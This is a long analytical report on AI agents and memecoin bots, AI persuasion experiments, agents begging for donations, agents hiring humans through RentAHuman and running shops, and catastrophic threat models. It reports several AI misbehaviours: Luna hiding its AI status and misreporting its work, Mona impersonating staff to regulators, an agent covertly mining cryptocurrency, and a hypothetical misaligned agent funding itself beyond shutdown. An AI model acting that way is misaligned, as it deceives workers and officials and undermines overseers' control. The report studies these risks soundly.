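Every trade costs a fee, so bots as a group can't profit from trading with one another. Bots can stay profitable as an industry only if other people, or the operators of worse bots, keep losing money.

Some outsiders evidently do buy these tokens, and many keep buying after bad results. Mongardini and Mei identified more than 17,000 addresses that lost a total of over $9.3 million to the schemes they studied, or roughly $550 each. Ding and colleagues examined the full trading histories of about 2,450 traders, excluding those active enough to be bots, and found that 830 consistently lost money and 182 consistently made money. The losers learned to avoid some tokens with fake comments and fake trades, but they still chose such tokens more often than the winners did.

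But fake comments can lead to purchases even if no person reads them. Long and Huang (2026), in *Manufactured Authenticity*, note that the instructions for several trading bots describe using the number of replies, the number of holders and the market capitalization to decide when to buy. A comment bot can add to the reply count and so cause a trading bot to buy, which raises the holder count that another bot uses.

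Copy trading, a service that automatically repeats the trades of a wallet the customer has chosen, makes it even harder to separate outsiders from bots. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a manipulator can build up a wallet with an impressive record, let copiers follow it into a token, and then sell to them. Software places the copier's order, but the money belongs to a person who chose to trust the wallet. That person is as useful to someone raising funds as a buyer who places their own order, but much less useful to someone recruiting helpers, because they may not know which token they own.

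If bots regularly drew in large crowds, ownership should spread. Long and Huang measured ownership in a sample of 4,000 tokens from creators who had each launched at least 15, using an index that equals 10,000 when one wallet holds everything and falls as ownership becomes more even. The lowest median was 1,818, equivalent to five or six equal holders, for creators with slow, varied launches that looked most like the work of individuals. For slower launchers who wrote little about their tokens, the median was 3,115, equivalent to about three. These figures leave out the pool and cover only the 20 largest accounts, so they miss small holders, but they are not evidence that thousands of outsiders were buying most of these tokens.

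Gafarov's data also suggest that bots can help a token more at the start than later. When wallets from a few large, fast teams bought a token, it was two to four times as likely as others to reach 20 SOL, or about $2,000. The difference was smaller at 60 SOL, and there was none at graduation, which requires more money. In many cases, the token already held 20 SOL by the time enough of a team's wallets had bought for Gafarov to detect the team. The wallets may have supplied much of that early money or joined a rise that others had started.

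Bots probably attract outsiders, but usually only a few, who bring little money. On a typical launch, bots mostly compete with other bots for the small sums a handful of people put in. They are likely to matter more when something else, such as a famous name or a news story, has already drawn a crowd, because they can then take a share of its money.

### What a language model adds

Language models add little to the fastest kind of trading. Snipers act within about two seconds of a launch, and a simple script can do that better than a model that reasons about the token first. A model can help write the script or decide which launches to target, but thousands of people already have access to tools that do this well enough.

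Language models make a bigger difference to bots that post messages. Older comment bots posted either short slogans, which were easy to vary but looked empty, or longer messages, which soon became repetitive. A language model can write thousands of different messages at little cost, each referring to the token's picture, the day's news or the previous comment. It can also give every account its own habits and opinions, and answer people's questions. The fox8 accounts had begun to do some of this with a 2023 model.

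This will make bots harder to count. Ding and colleagues treated comments that mentioned other users as very likely human, because the bots they knew of didn't hold conversations. A bot built on a current model can easily hold one, so a similar detector would class it as a person. Future studies could therefore report fewer comment bots even as their number grows. Patterns of behavior, such as many accounts replying to one another or sharing a source of money, should remain more useful for detecting bots than the text of their comments.

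A separate question is whether better writing sells more tokens. Long and Huang analyzed 996,834 tokens from 50,895 wallets that had each launched at least 15 tokens, and grouped the wallets by how they operated. They scored each token's description for stock promotional phrases, such as "Welcome to the future of", and for repetitive wording. The score doesn't distinguish between text written by a person, a template or an AI, but it does show how polished-sounding sales language performs.

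| How the wallet launched tokens | Tokens with at least one reply | Tokens that graduated |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast, few stock phrases | 64.9% | 3.24% |
| Slower, little description | 60.4% | 2.29% |
| Many stock phrases | 71.6% | 1.10% |
| Slow, varied descriptions | 69.7% | 1.46% |

The wallets that relied most on stock phrases got the most replies but had the fewest tokens graduate. The wording may have little to do with the replies, since the link between the two disappeared when Long and Huang controlled for the month of launch, the length of the description and whether there was a picture. Some of the replies may also have come from bots.

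Current models might be best at talking to one person for days and adapting to their answers, which none of this tests. Experiments on persuasion are better evidence about that skill. It would be most useful after a token had caught somebody's attention, when the task is to get them to put in more money or keep them from selling.

Buyers can use language models too. Luo and colleagues built a system that uses several models to assess a token, choose a wallet to copy and decide when to buy, and tested it on past data from 6,000 memecoins. The wallets it chose made an average of 14% per token, and someone copying them would have made about 3% after delays and costs. Gafarov's simulated followers, who used a simpler rule, lost money in every version. A 3% gain on past data could easily disappear in live trading, especially once manipulators start building wallets to fool the system. But if many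 buyers adopted such tools, an agent's promotion of a token would have to work on other models as well as on people.

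## Can an AI win followers and donations with a story alone?

People who bought GOAT or LOBSTAR could hope to sell at a profit. An agent that offers neither profit nor wages has to persuade people with an argument, a cause or a plea for help. In experiments, a few minutes of conversation with a language model have led people to change their opinions, sign petitions and give away small sums. Outside experiments, some people have spent months spreading text that their chatbots wrote, while agents that emailed strangers to ask for money seem to have received almost nothing.

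### Changing opinions

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and then rated the statement again. Those who talked with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved almost 12 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. In the first experiment, which used an older version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

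A conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so the bots that leave comments under tokens are using the less persuasive method.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. They also had the model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the one it predicted would persuade best, a job Andy Ayrey did by hand when he chose among Truth Terminal's drafts. This raised the effect of a small, free model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. An agent therefore doesn't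 need the most advanced model to be persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage seems to have come from speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims mattered more than whether they were true. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

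When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An agent that needed supporters for a year would have to keep talking to them.

### From opinions to actions

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to do things that took at least a little more effort or money than agreeing with a statement. After about seven minutes with a model, participants could sign a real petition by entering their name and email address on another website. They could also give part of a cash bonus to the group behind the petition, or click on a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for it. The 2026 study with the debaters included a separate donation experiment, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to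 the charity Save the Children.

| What participants could do | Extra effect of talking to the AI |
|---|---|
| Sign a real petition | 13 percentage points more likely in one experiment, 20 in another |
| Give part of a bonus to the petition's sponsor | 8 pence more |
| Click up to 100 times to raise money | 2.3 more clicks |
| Give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children | 21 pence more |

Professional fundraisers also took part in the Save the Children experiment. They came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity in real campaigns, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Their conversations raised about 7 pence more than the control conversations, a third of the increase the AI achieved. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on the amount donated.

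At 21 pence per conversation, raising an extra £1,000 would take about 4,700 ten-minute conversations. Software can hold thousands of conversations at once, so the hard part would be finding 4,700 people willing to talk. The researchers had paid their participants, who were giving away money they had only just received, and to a famous charity instead of an AI. Even when the bonus was between £2 and £4, in the petition study, the conversation added only 12 pence.

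AI's advantage is smaller in short appeals. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed about 1,300 people posts asking for donations, some written by GPT-4.5 and some by humans. Readers could divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The AI's posts raised slightly more. The human writers were students and members of the public, so a professional might have matched the AI.

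Of these experiments, the clicking task came closest to asking for unpaid work, and its result was the least convincing. The increase of 2.3 clicks was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions, the one on child poverty, was excluded. None of the experiments asked people to invest, so they don't show how many would buy a token after talking to an AI.

The petition study also found that the models and instructions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An agent looking for helpers would therefore do better to search for sympathetic people than to argue with doubters. If it wanted help for itself, it might start with people who already believe that AIs have feelings.

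### People who post for their chatbots

Some chatbot users have already done a lot of unpaid work of this kind. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who posted text on Reddit on behalf of "personas", characters that had emerged in their conversations with chatbots. Many of these personas claimed to be conscious, called for AI rights and wrote mystical passages about spirals. Users shared "seeds", pieces of text that can make another chatbot take on a similar persona. Other posts seemed meant to end up in future models' training data. Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it also harms its user.

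Lopez found these cases by reading Reddit accounts. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a related article, describes a search of hundreds of accounts or more. In a discussion below the original post, Lopez said they had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the true number was between 2,000 and tens of thousands, but admitted to not being very organized about collecting data. The cases are good evidence that the behavior exists, but the estimate of how common it is remains a rough guess.

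It is much harder to tell whether the chatbots sought this effort. Lopez suspects that the personas are pursuing goals of their own, and thinks they feed their users' sense of importance to get them to act. Some readers replied that the chatbots mostly reflected ideas the users had brought to them. The effort could also have arisen without anyone planning it. If chatbots produce thousands of strange texts and a few include a request to share them, those few will get copied more than the rest. After several rounds of copying, most texts in circulation will include such a request.

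*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response on a personal blog, argues that the underlying model matters more than Lopez allows, because the vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o. Other models could continue a persona but rarely started one. This suggests that something about GPT-4o encouraged personas to appear, but GPT-4o was also the standard model in ChatGPT, by far the most popular chatbot, so it would probably have produced most of the cases anyway. To settle the question, researchers would need complete conversations, including those in which no persona appeared.

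Whatever the cause, the users mostly just copied and posted text. This took no money or special skill, and the result didn't have to meet any standard. An agent that wanted a hundred people to keep doing this for months might well succeed, but Lopez's cases don't show that it could get the same people to carry out a series of different tasks.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o was also the subject of a much larger campaign. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. OpenAI finally retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a petition with about 20,000 signatures, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

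The campaign's posts and petitions are public, but nobody knows how many people did more than sign. The researcher Huiqian Lai analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the protest. Some users wrote about losing a tool they relied on for work, and others about losing a companion.

There is little sign that GPT-4o organized any of this. It could not contact users who hadn't opened a conversation, and a decision by OpenAI set off the protest. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, mentions death threats that users sent to OpenAI employees in the model's own words. Even if that is accurate, helping an angry user write a message is different from starting a campaign. Still, a model that makes many people fond of it may gain defenders without organizing them. GPT-4o's defenders got what they wanted within days in 2025, probably in part because many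 were paying customers.

### Agents that begged for $20

In September 2026, journalists and academics began complaining about emails from AI agents seeking money. The agents were on iLands, a platform that the startup PawLogic had launched in July. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. One agent, Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 and that finding work was "a survival mechanic for me".

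In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies the moral status of AI, said he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Most asked for a donation or paid work, and nearly all began by mentioning his research. The agents had apparently worked out who was most likely to be sympathetic.

People set up the agents, but they may not have written or ordered the emails. Anyone can create an agent on iLands and give it a task with very little instruction. Tangermann reports that PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, told one recipient that neither the company nor any person had chosen whom to email or how to phrase the message. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this. Even if Tang's account is true, PawLogic created the need for money by charging agents for everything they do.

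They pay in "tokens", which on iLands are computing credits unrelated to any blockchain. A thousand cost about $1. Smith (2026) shared a post in which Tang said that a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spends 230 a day on average. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", which Tang called a recoverable state. At the time, 173 of more than 27,000 agents, or about 0.6%, were in Deep Rest. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) says that a dormant agent keeps its history and possessions.

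The threat of being shut down was true only in a weak sense. An agent without tokens would stop working until it got more, but PawLogic would not delete it. At the average rate of spending, $20 would keep an agent running for about 87 days, far more than it needed to last until the next day.

There is no public figure for how much the agents raised altogether, but the results reported for individual agents are poor. Yun's paid service had received no orders in 26 days. Another agent, Valdris, wrote a short adventure for the game Dungeons & Dragons and priced it at 2,500 tokens, or $2.50. Codega (2026), in *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module*, called it "utter garbage", and the games site Rascal refused to advertise it. Koebler notes that many of the emails were about how little money the agents were making. Agents that had found customers would have had less reason to send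 such emails, so the average agent may have done slightly better than these reports suggest.

Agents outside iLands have sent similar emails. One called Kudzu ran on a laptop, and its creator had told it to earn money. *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the agent's own account, it had tried six markets and earned $0, while its creator had spent $147.17 on computing. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent wrote that its instructions forbade it from forging documents or claiming to be human, according to the email quoted in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026).

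Truth Terminal had done far better with its wish list for Marc Andreessen in 2024, when such agents were still a novelty. By September 2026, anyone could create an agent that wrote a touching email, so people like Sebo were getting several a day. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes a freelance writer who received a dozen of them in three days and was angry that bots were trying to take his work.

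The iLands agents were also fairly honest. They generally admitted to being AI, and both Yun and Valdris decided against contacting a publication after reading its rules on AI-written work. An agent willing to pose as a sick child or a stranded friend might raise much more, as human scammers do. But it would then depend on people not finding out what it was, which would make it harder to build a lasting following.

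### Swarms that imitate a movement

Forty agents that separately ask the same professor for money look like spam, but they might look like a movement if their accounts seem to belong to different people, with one asking for help and the others vouching for it. Schroeder and colleagues warn about this kind of coordination in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They use "swarm" to mean a group of AI-run accounts that keep their identities over time, work toward a shared goal and adjust to people's responses with little human supervision.

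The article predicts that AI swarms could join online communities and create the false impression that many independent people agree, which could change what real members believe and do. It also predicts that swarms will fill the web with text that will influence future models. These are forecasts in a policy paper, which doesn't report a new experiment or document a full swarm changing how a real community behaves.

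The evidence for the forecast comes from earlier research on parts of the problem. Language models can persuade people in conversation, people tend to follow what they think is the majority, and the fox8 accounts had already used a language model to write their posts. Each of these findings makes the forecast more plausible. But an account can persuade only people who pay attention to it, and past campaigns have often struggled to reach anyone new. A 2023 study by Eady and colleagues of Russian influence accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. It found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. Those accounts were much worse at conversation than a current model would be, so a modern swarm could do better, but it would have to get people's attention first.

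A swarm would probably help an agent most at the start, when a cause has no supporters and nobody wants to be first. Bots already do this crudely by posing as fans of a new token.

### What a token adds

A token can help with two problems that a story leaves unsolved. The first is recruitment, because donors, unlike token holders, gain nothing when their friends join. Suppose an agent persuades 100 people by itself. If each person who joins brings in an average of 0.5 others, the total reaches 200, and if each brings in 0.9, it reaches 1,000. Believers sometimes recruit for free, as Lopez's chatbot users did, but a token also gives people who don't care about the story a reason to spread it.

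The second problem is showing people that others have already joined. Yun could only tell each recipient that nobody had bought anything yet, which was unlikely to attract buyers. A rising token price shows that others are buying. A crowdfunding page can also display its total, but donors lose nothing by waiting a week, whereas a token buyer who waits may have to pay twice as much. A falling price has the opposite effect, because it shows that others are leaving. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o for months had no price chart on which they could see others leave.

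The creators of Kudzu and Lobstar Wilde both told their agents to make money. Kudzu earned nothing from its labor, while the tokens that strangers gave Lobstar Wilde later sold for about $40,000. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Lobstar Wilde's creator at OpenAI and its large starting fund also made its story more appealing.

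## Can AI agents hire people and direct their work?

An agent with money can hire people, even though Kudzu couldn't sell its own labor. The $40,000 that a stranger got for Lobstar Wilde's tokens would have paid for 1,600 jobs at $25 each. Since early 2026, websites have offered to connect AI agents with people who will run errands for them, and a few agents have managed staff in a shop or café. So far, the websites have attracted far more workers than jobs, and the agents that manage staff have relied heavily on human partners.

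### Ordering an errand through software

RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, is by far the largest of these websites. Suppose an agent is checking whether a shop in Chicago is still open. It sends the site a description of the task, the place, the pay and the evidence required, such as a photograph of the shopfront. It can do this through an API, which lets programs use the site without clicking through web pages. People apply, and the agent picks one. The platform holds the payment in escrow and releases it once the worker has uploaded the photograph and the agent has approved it.

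Escrow helps because the agent and the worker don't know each other. The worker can see that the money exists, and the agent doesn't have to pay before it has seen a result. But the agent still decides whether the result is good enough, as the payer did with the misspelled tattoo on pump.fun's bounty service.

An agent doesn't need a token to use RentAHuman. In the first study of the site, 290 of the 303 bounties were priced in dollars or euros and 13 in cryptocurrency. A token could supply the money, but the agent would usually have to convert it to dollars or euros first.

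### Half a million workers and 295 filled places

For that study, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every bounty that was publicly visible on February 20, about two weeks after the launch. A bounty can have more than one place, so a single post might seek 500 people to follow the same Instagram account.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered workers, according to the site | 539,000 |
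| Applications | 50,953 |
| Places on offer | 12,049 |
| Places filled | 295 |

About 2.4% of the places had been filled. The paper reports that 97.4% of bounties were filled or partly filled, but this comes from dividing 295 filled places by 303 bounties. That figure can't be right, because more than half of the bounties were still open and posters had cancelled another 16.5%. The number of applications is uncertain, because the paper's counts for each posting method add up to only 29,953. Either way, there were at least 100 applications for every place filled.

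Nine bounties, mostly for social media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295 filled places. Such campaigns typically paid about $1 per worker, compared with a median of $25 across all the bounties, so workers mostly took the simplest and lowest-paid work on offer.

Even a filled place shows only that the poster accepted somebody, not that the person did the job or got paid. Posters had marked 37 bounties as completed, but 35 of these had no filled places. Escrow doesn't protect someone who does the work while applying. One of the researchers applied for a bounty for following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application and so never owed any money.

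The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days on RentAHuman and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent contacted him even though he charged only $5 an hour, so he began applying for jobs himself. He applied for a $10 bounty to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but never heard back. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

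By December 2026 the site claimed more than 787,000 profiles, but it doesn't report how many of those people had ever been paid. Registering or applying takes very little effort, and one person can apply for dozens of jobs. The large numbers show that many people would consider working for an AI if it paid, but they are weak evidence that an agent could get a particular job done by a deadline.

### How many of the employers were AIs?

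Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the February bounties (32.7%) to programmatic channels: 52 to the API and 47 to a connection designed for language models. Software may have posted more, since programs can also operate the ordinary website. But a person can write a script that posts bounties, or tell an agent exactly what to post, so these 99 bounties don't represent 99 decisions by an AI to hire someone.

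Some of the posts do look like an agent's own work. An account called Clawdia asked for someone to bring a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another, Bubo Dangerson, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, gave detailed measurements and explained, "I need a body". The offer received 31 applications. Of the accounts connected through the language-model channel, the busiest posted 20 bounties, typically 28 seconds apart. Software must have done the posting at that speed, but either a person or an agent could have wanted the work done.

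One automated system, GroundAssist, asked workers to phone a public library and send what they learned to a web address. Mehta and Deshkumar describe it as a closed loop that needed no human in the middle. But some of the addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which refers to whatever computer is using it, so workers who followed the instructions would have sent their answers to their own machines. This is good evidence that no person had checked those posts, and also a reason to doubt that the loop always worked.

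By the end of May, few listings named an AI as the employer. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings, 980 from RentAHuman and one from a rival site. Another rival had no listings. Posters had already cancelled 531 of the 981. Removing advertisements and other posts that offered no task left 779 listings, of which 72 (about 9%) had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester.

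Those 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and half were under one name. That name also appeared on 13 listings labeled as human, so the labels don't reliably show who was in charge. They can also describe agents as human. In February, the site's data described the posters of 300 of the 303 bounties as human, including those who used programmatic channels. Workers therefore could not reliably tell whether they were applying to a person or a program.

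The German newspaper Die Zeit investigated the same question by interviewing people whom bots had supposedly hired. According to a blog post by Artificial Studio (2026), the investigation found that AIs were not hiring people on a large scale. This is a second-hand summary, but it fits both studies. RentAHuman has shown that an agent can post a job and that people will apply, but neither study followed a job from an AI's decision to hire through to finished, paid work.

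### Can simple rules catch harmful jobs?

Some of the February bounties were plainly abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted them into six classes: creating fake accounts, impersonating somebody at work, gathering information about places or people, inflating social media followings, getting around login checks, and referral fraud. Their counts add up to 35 bounties, or about 12% of the total. Human employers post abusive jobs too. The paper cites earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary hiring site.

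The two researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules. Some flagged posts containing phrases associated with fake accounts, shared passwords or impersonation. Others flagged posts that moved the conversation to another service, or that offered many places at a very low price. Together the rules flagged 52 bounties, and the researchers judged 51 of them abusive.

This result probably overstates how well the rules work. The paper counts 51 abusive bounties here but only 35 in its six classes, and it doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also wrote the rules after reading and labeling the same 303 bounties they tested them on. A fair test would use new posts, preferably from people who knew about the rules and were trying to get past them. Mehta and Deshkumar note that a poster could evade the rules by rewording a request or splitting a large job into several small ones.

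In the May audit, YeckehZaare first used handwritten rules to detect what listings asked for, then had people read every listing. The rules caught only about 10% of the listings that asked workers to prove their identity, which is a reason to be cautious about keywords. A language model reading each post would presumably do much better than either set of rules.

Even a careful reader could miss a harmful project that is split into innocent-looking tasks. For example, one worker photographs a building, a second phones to ask when it closes, and a third collects a parcel. If the requests come from different accounts, a filter that checks each post separately wouldn't flag them. The workers can't see how their tasks are connected either, and may face legal trouble for helping with something they didn't understand.

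### A charity drive and a reading in the park

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives several agents their own computers, a shared chat and a common goal, and lets the public watch. The first goal, in spring 2025, was to raise as much money as possible for a charity. Four agents chose Helen Keller International, set up a donation page and promoted it on Twitter. They raised roughly $2,000 in about a month, some of it for a second charity, Malaria Consortium.

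The agents then had to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. In June 2025, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear it. This was a small turnout for several weeks of planning, but the agents had gathered strangers in one place without paying them.

People helped with both projects. Sage set the goals and supplied the computers, viewers gave the agents advice in the chat, and a human volunteer hosted the reading. Donations went to the charities through a fundraising site, so the agents never had money to spend. Much of the interest probably came from novelty, as it had with Truth Terminal. The agents ran on 2025 models, and current ones would likely make fewer mistakes.

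### Shops with an AI manager

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Later that month it opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. Both agents hired human staff.

| | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Advertised jobs, interviewed applicants, chose staff, stock and prices | Signed the lease, employed the staff, approved large purchases, carried out a dismissal |
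| Stockholm café | Advertised jobs, applied for permits, ordered supplies, sent staff instructions | Signed the lease, made and served the food, pointed out mistaken orders |

The hiring worked. Moneywise reports that Luna posted the jobs on Indeed and interviewed people with the camera off. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona advertised on LinkedIn, arranged electricity and internet, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. These tasks involve many different forms, companies and officials, and would have been a serious obstacle for an agent a year or two earlier.

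In August, Andon Labs dismissed a worker at a shop managed by its AI agent, Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs' staff told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Their involvement shows that Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson was overstating when he told Fortune (2026) that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker.

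Andon Labs also formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. It gave Luna $100,000 to start with and signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total. An agent working alone would have to find a landlord who would accept a program as a tenant, or a person willing to sign the lease for it.

Neither business has made money. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setting up. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that in November most days still brought fewer than ten purchases. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. In September the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarized a local reporter's visit to Luna's shop as finding no customers,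 nothing useful, and heavy losses. New shops and cafés with human managers often lose money too, and neither experiment has a matching human-run business for comparison. Still, an agent running a business like these would need another source of income to pay its workers.

RentAHuman reports a similar experiment. Y Combinator, one of its investors, lists an AI-managed laundromat among the company's "live deployments" in an online profile titled *RentAHuman*. The profile doesn't say how many people work there, what the agent decides or whether the laundromat makes a profit.

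### Checking work from a distance

An agent that hires people for a physical job usually learns the result from what they send back. In the May audit, 37% of the listings asked for a photograph and 27% for a video. Both are now easy to fake, as the many AI-generated pictures of tattooed foreheads on pump.fun showed.

Hiring several people for the same job helps only if the agent can tell good work from bad. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must succeed, and each worker has an 80% chance of doing a part properly. With one worker per part, the whole project succeeds about 11% of the time. With three independent workers per part, the chance rises to 92%, provided the agent always recognizes a good result. At $25 a job, the extra workers raise the cost from $250 to $750, so money isn't the main obstacle for small jobs like these. If the job is to take a photograph, for example, an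 agent that can't tell a real one from a fake gains much less from the second and third workers.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of work up to August 2026, finds the same imbalance in research on agents generally. It concludes that the evidence for agents' growing range of actions is more convincing than the evidence that anyone can verify the results or recover from failures. A hiring site lets an agent do many more things, but the agent still has to find out what happened.

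### Dividing up skilled work

Following an Instagram account takes one sentence to explain, and 500 people can do it without knowing about one another. Skilled work is harder to divide, because one person's output has to fit with another's and a mistake in one part can hold up the rest. The manager has to remember what everyone is doing, notice when the plan is wrong and change the instructions.

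Mona struggled with this even in a small café. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' report that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. An Andon Labs employee blamed some of the odd purchases on Mona forgetting earlier orders once they no longer fit into the text it could read at one time.

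Better records should prevent many of these mistakes, and stronger models would make fewer of them. As of August, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was well behind the best models available by the end of the year. The egg problem is different because Mona had no information about what was in the kitchen until the baristas told it. A worker hired for one errand has less reason to correct the plan, and may never see enough of it to notice a mistake.

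Agents have tried to hire skilled people online. In February, one account that apparently belonged to a coding assistant posted seven bounties for software and design work on RentAHuman. Software is a promising field for such hiring because an agent can test a program itself rather than rely on a photograph. But the study doesn't show whether anyone delivered the work.

### Keeping workers' trust

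People have good reasons to be wary of an AI that offers them a job. Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told reporters that he had worried about AI scams. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch announcement, says that Luna chose not to tell candidates it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written incident database entry, says that Luna also made false statements about what it had done in the shop and monitored its employees. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

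Lies like these may solve an immediate problem but create a larger one later. An agent that needs each worker only once can get away with angering some of them, especially since the median bounty in February drew 29 applications. For a project that takes months, it needs people to come back, report bad news honestly and sometimes spend their own money before it repays them. Paying promptly would earn some of their trust, and would be enough to set an agent apart from the employers that Rogers and Mehta and Deshkumar met on RentAHuman.

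Luna kept some of its staff. One employee who had worked at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires in August that it was the easiest job he had ever had, partly because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He had steady pay from a legal employer and very little supervision, so his staying is weak evidence that he would follow an unusual or risky instruction from Luna, or keep working if Andon Labs stopped paying him.

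## By what steps could this become a catastrophic risk?

Nothing that agents have done so far with tokens or hired workers has come close to causing a catastrophe. Several writers have described how that could change, and four of their threat models (step-by-step accounts of how a harm could come about) are relevant here. In the first, a misaligned agent raises money for computing power and human helpers. In the second, a person uses many agents to recruit for a harmful project. In the third, an agent that nobody can switch off has token holders who profit as it grows. In the fourth, an AI wins broad public support before it seeks power.

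### A misaligned agent that raises money

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells an agent to increase their cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. The agent might do this because the instruction didn't rule out harmful methods, or because training gave it goals of its own, nearly all of which would be easier to achieve with money. To become a large-scale danger, the agent would have to raise a lot of money, keep it, and spend it on computers to run copies of itself or on people who can do what it can't.

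At least one agent has already tried to get money without being asked. Marino and Juels cite a case in which Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency. The case doesn't show that the agent had any plan for the money.

Their main claim is that cryptocurrencies and smart contracts give agents three advantages that a bank account would not. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically when certain conditions are met.

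The first advantage is autonomy. Banks and courts can't easily freeze a wallet, reverse a payment or delete a smart contract, so a pyramid scheme could keep taking people's money even after the agent that created it had stopped running. The second is anonymity. Wallets have addresses instead of names, so investigators may be unable to trace a scheme to a particular agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person is behind it.

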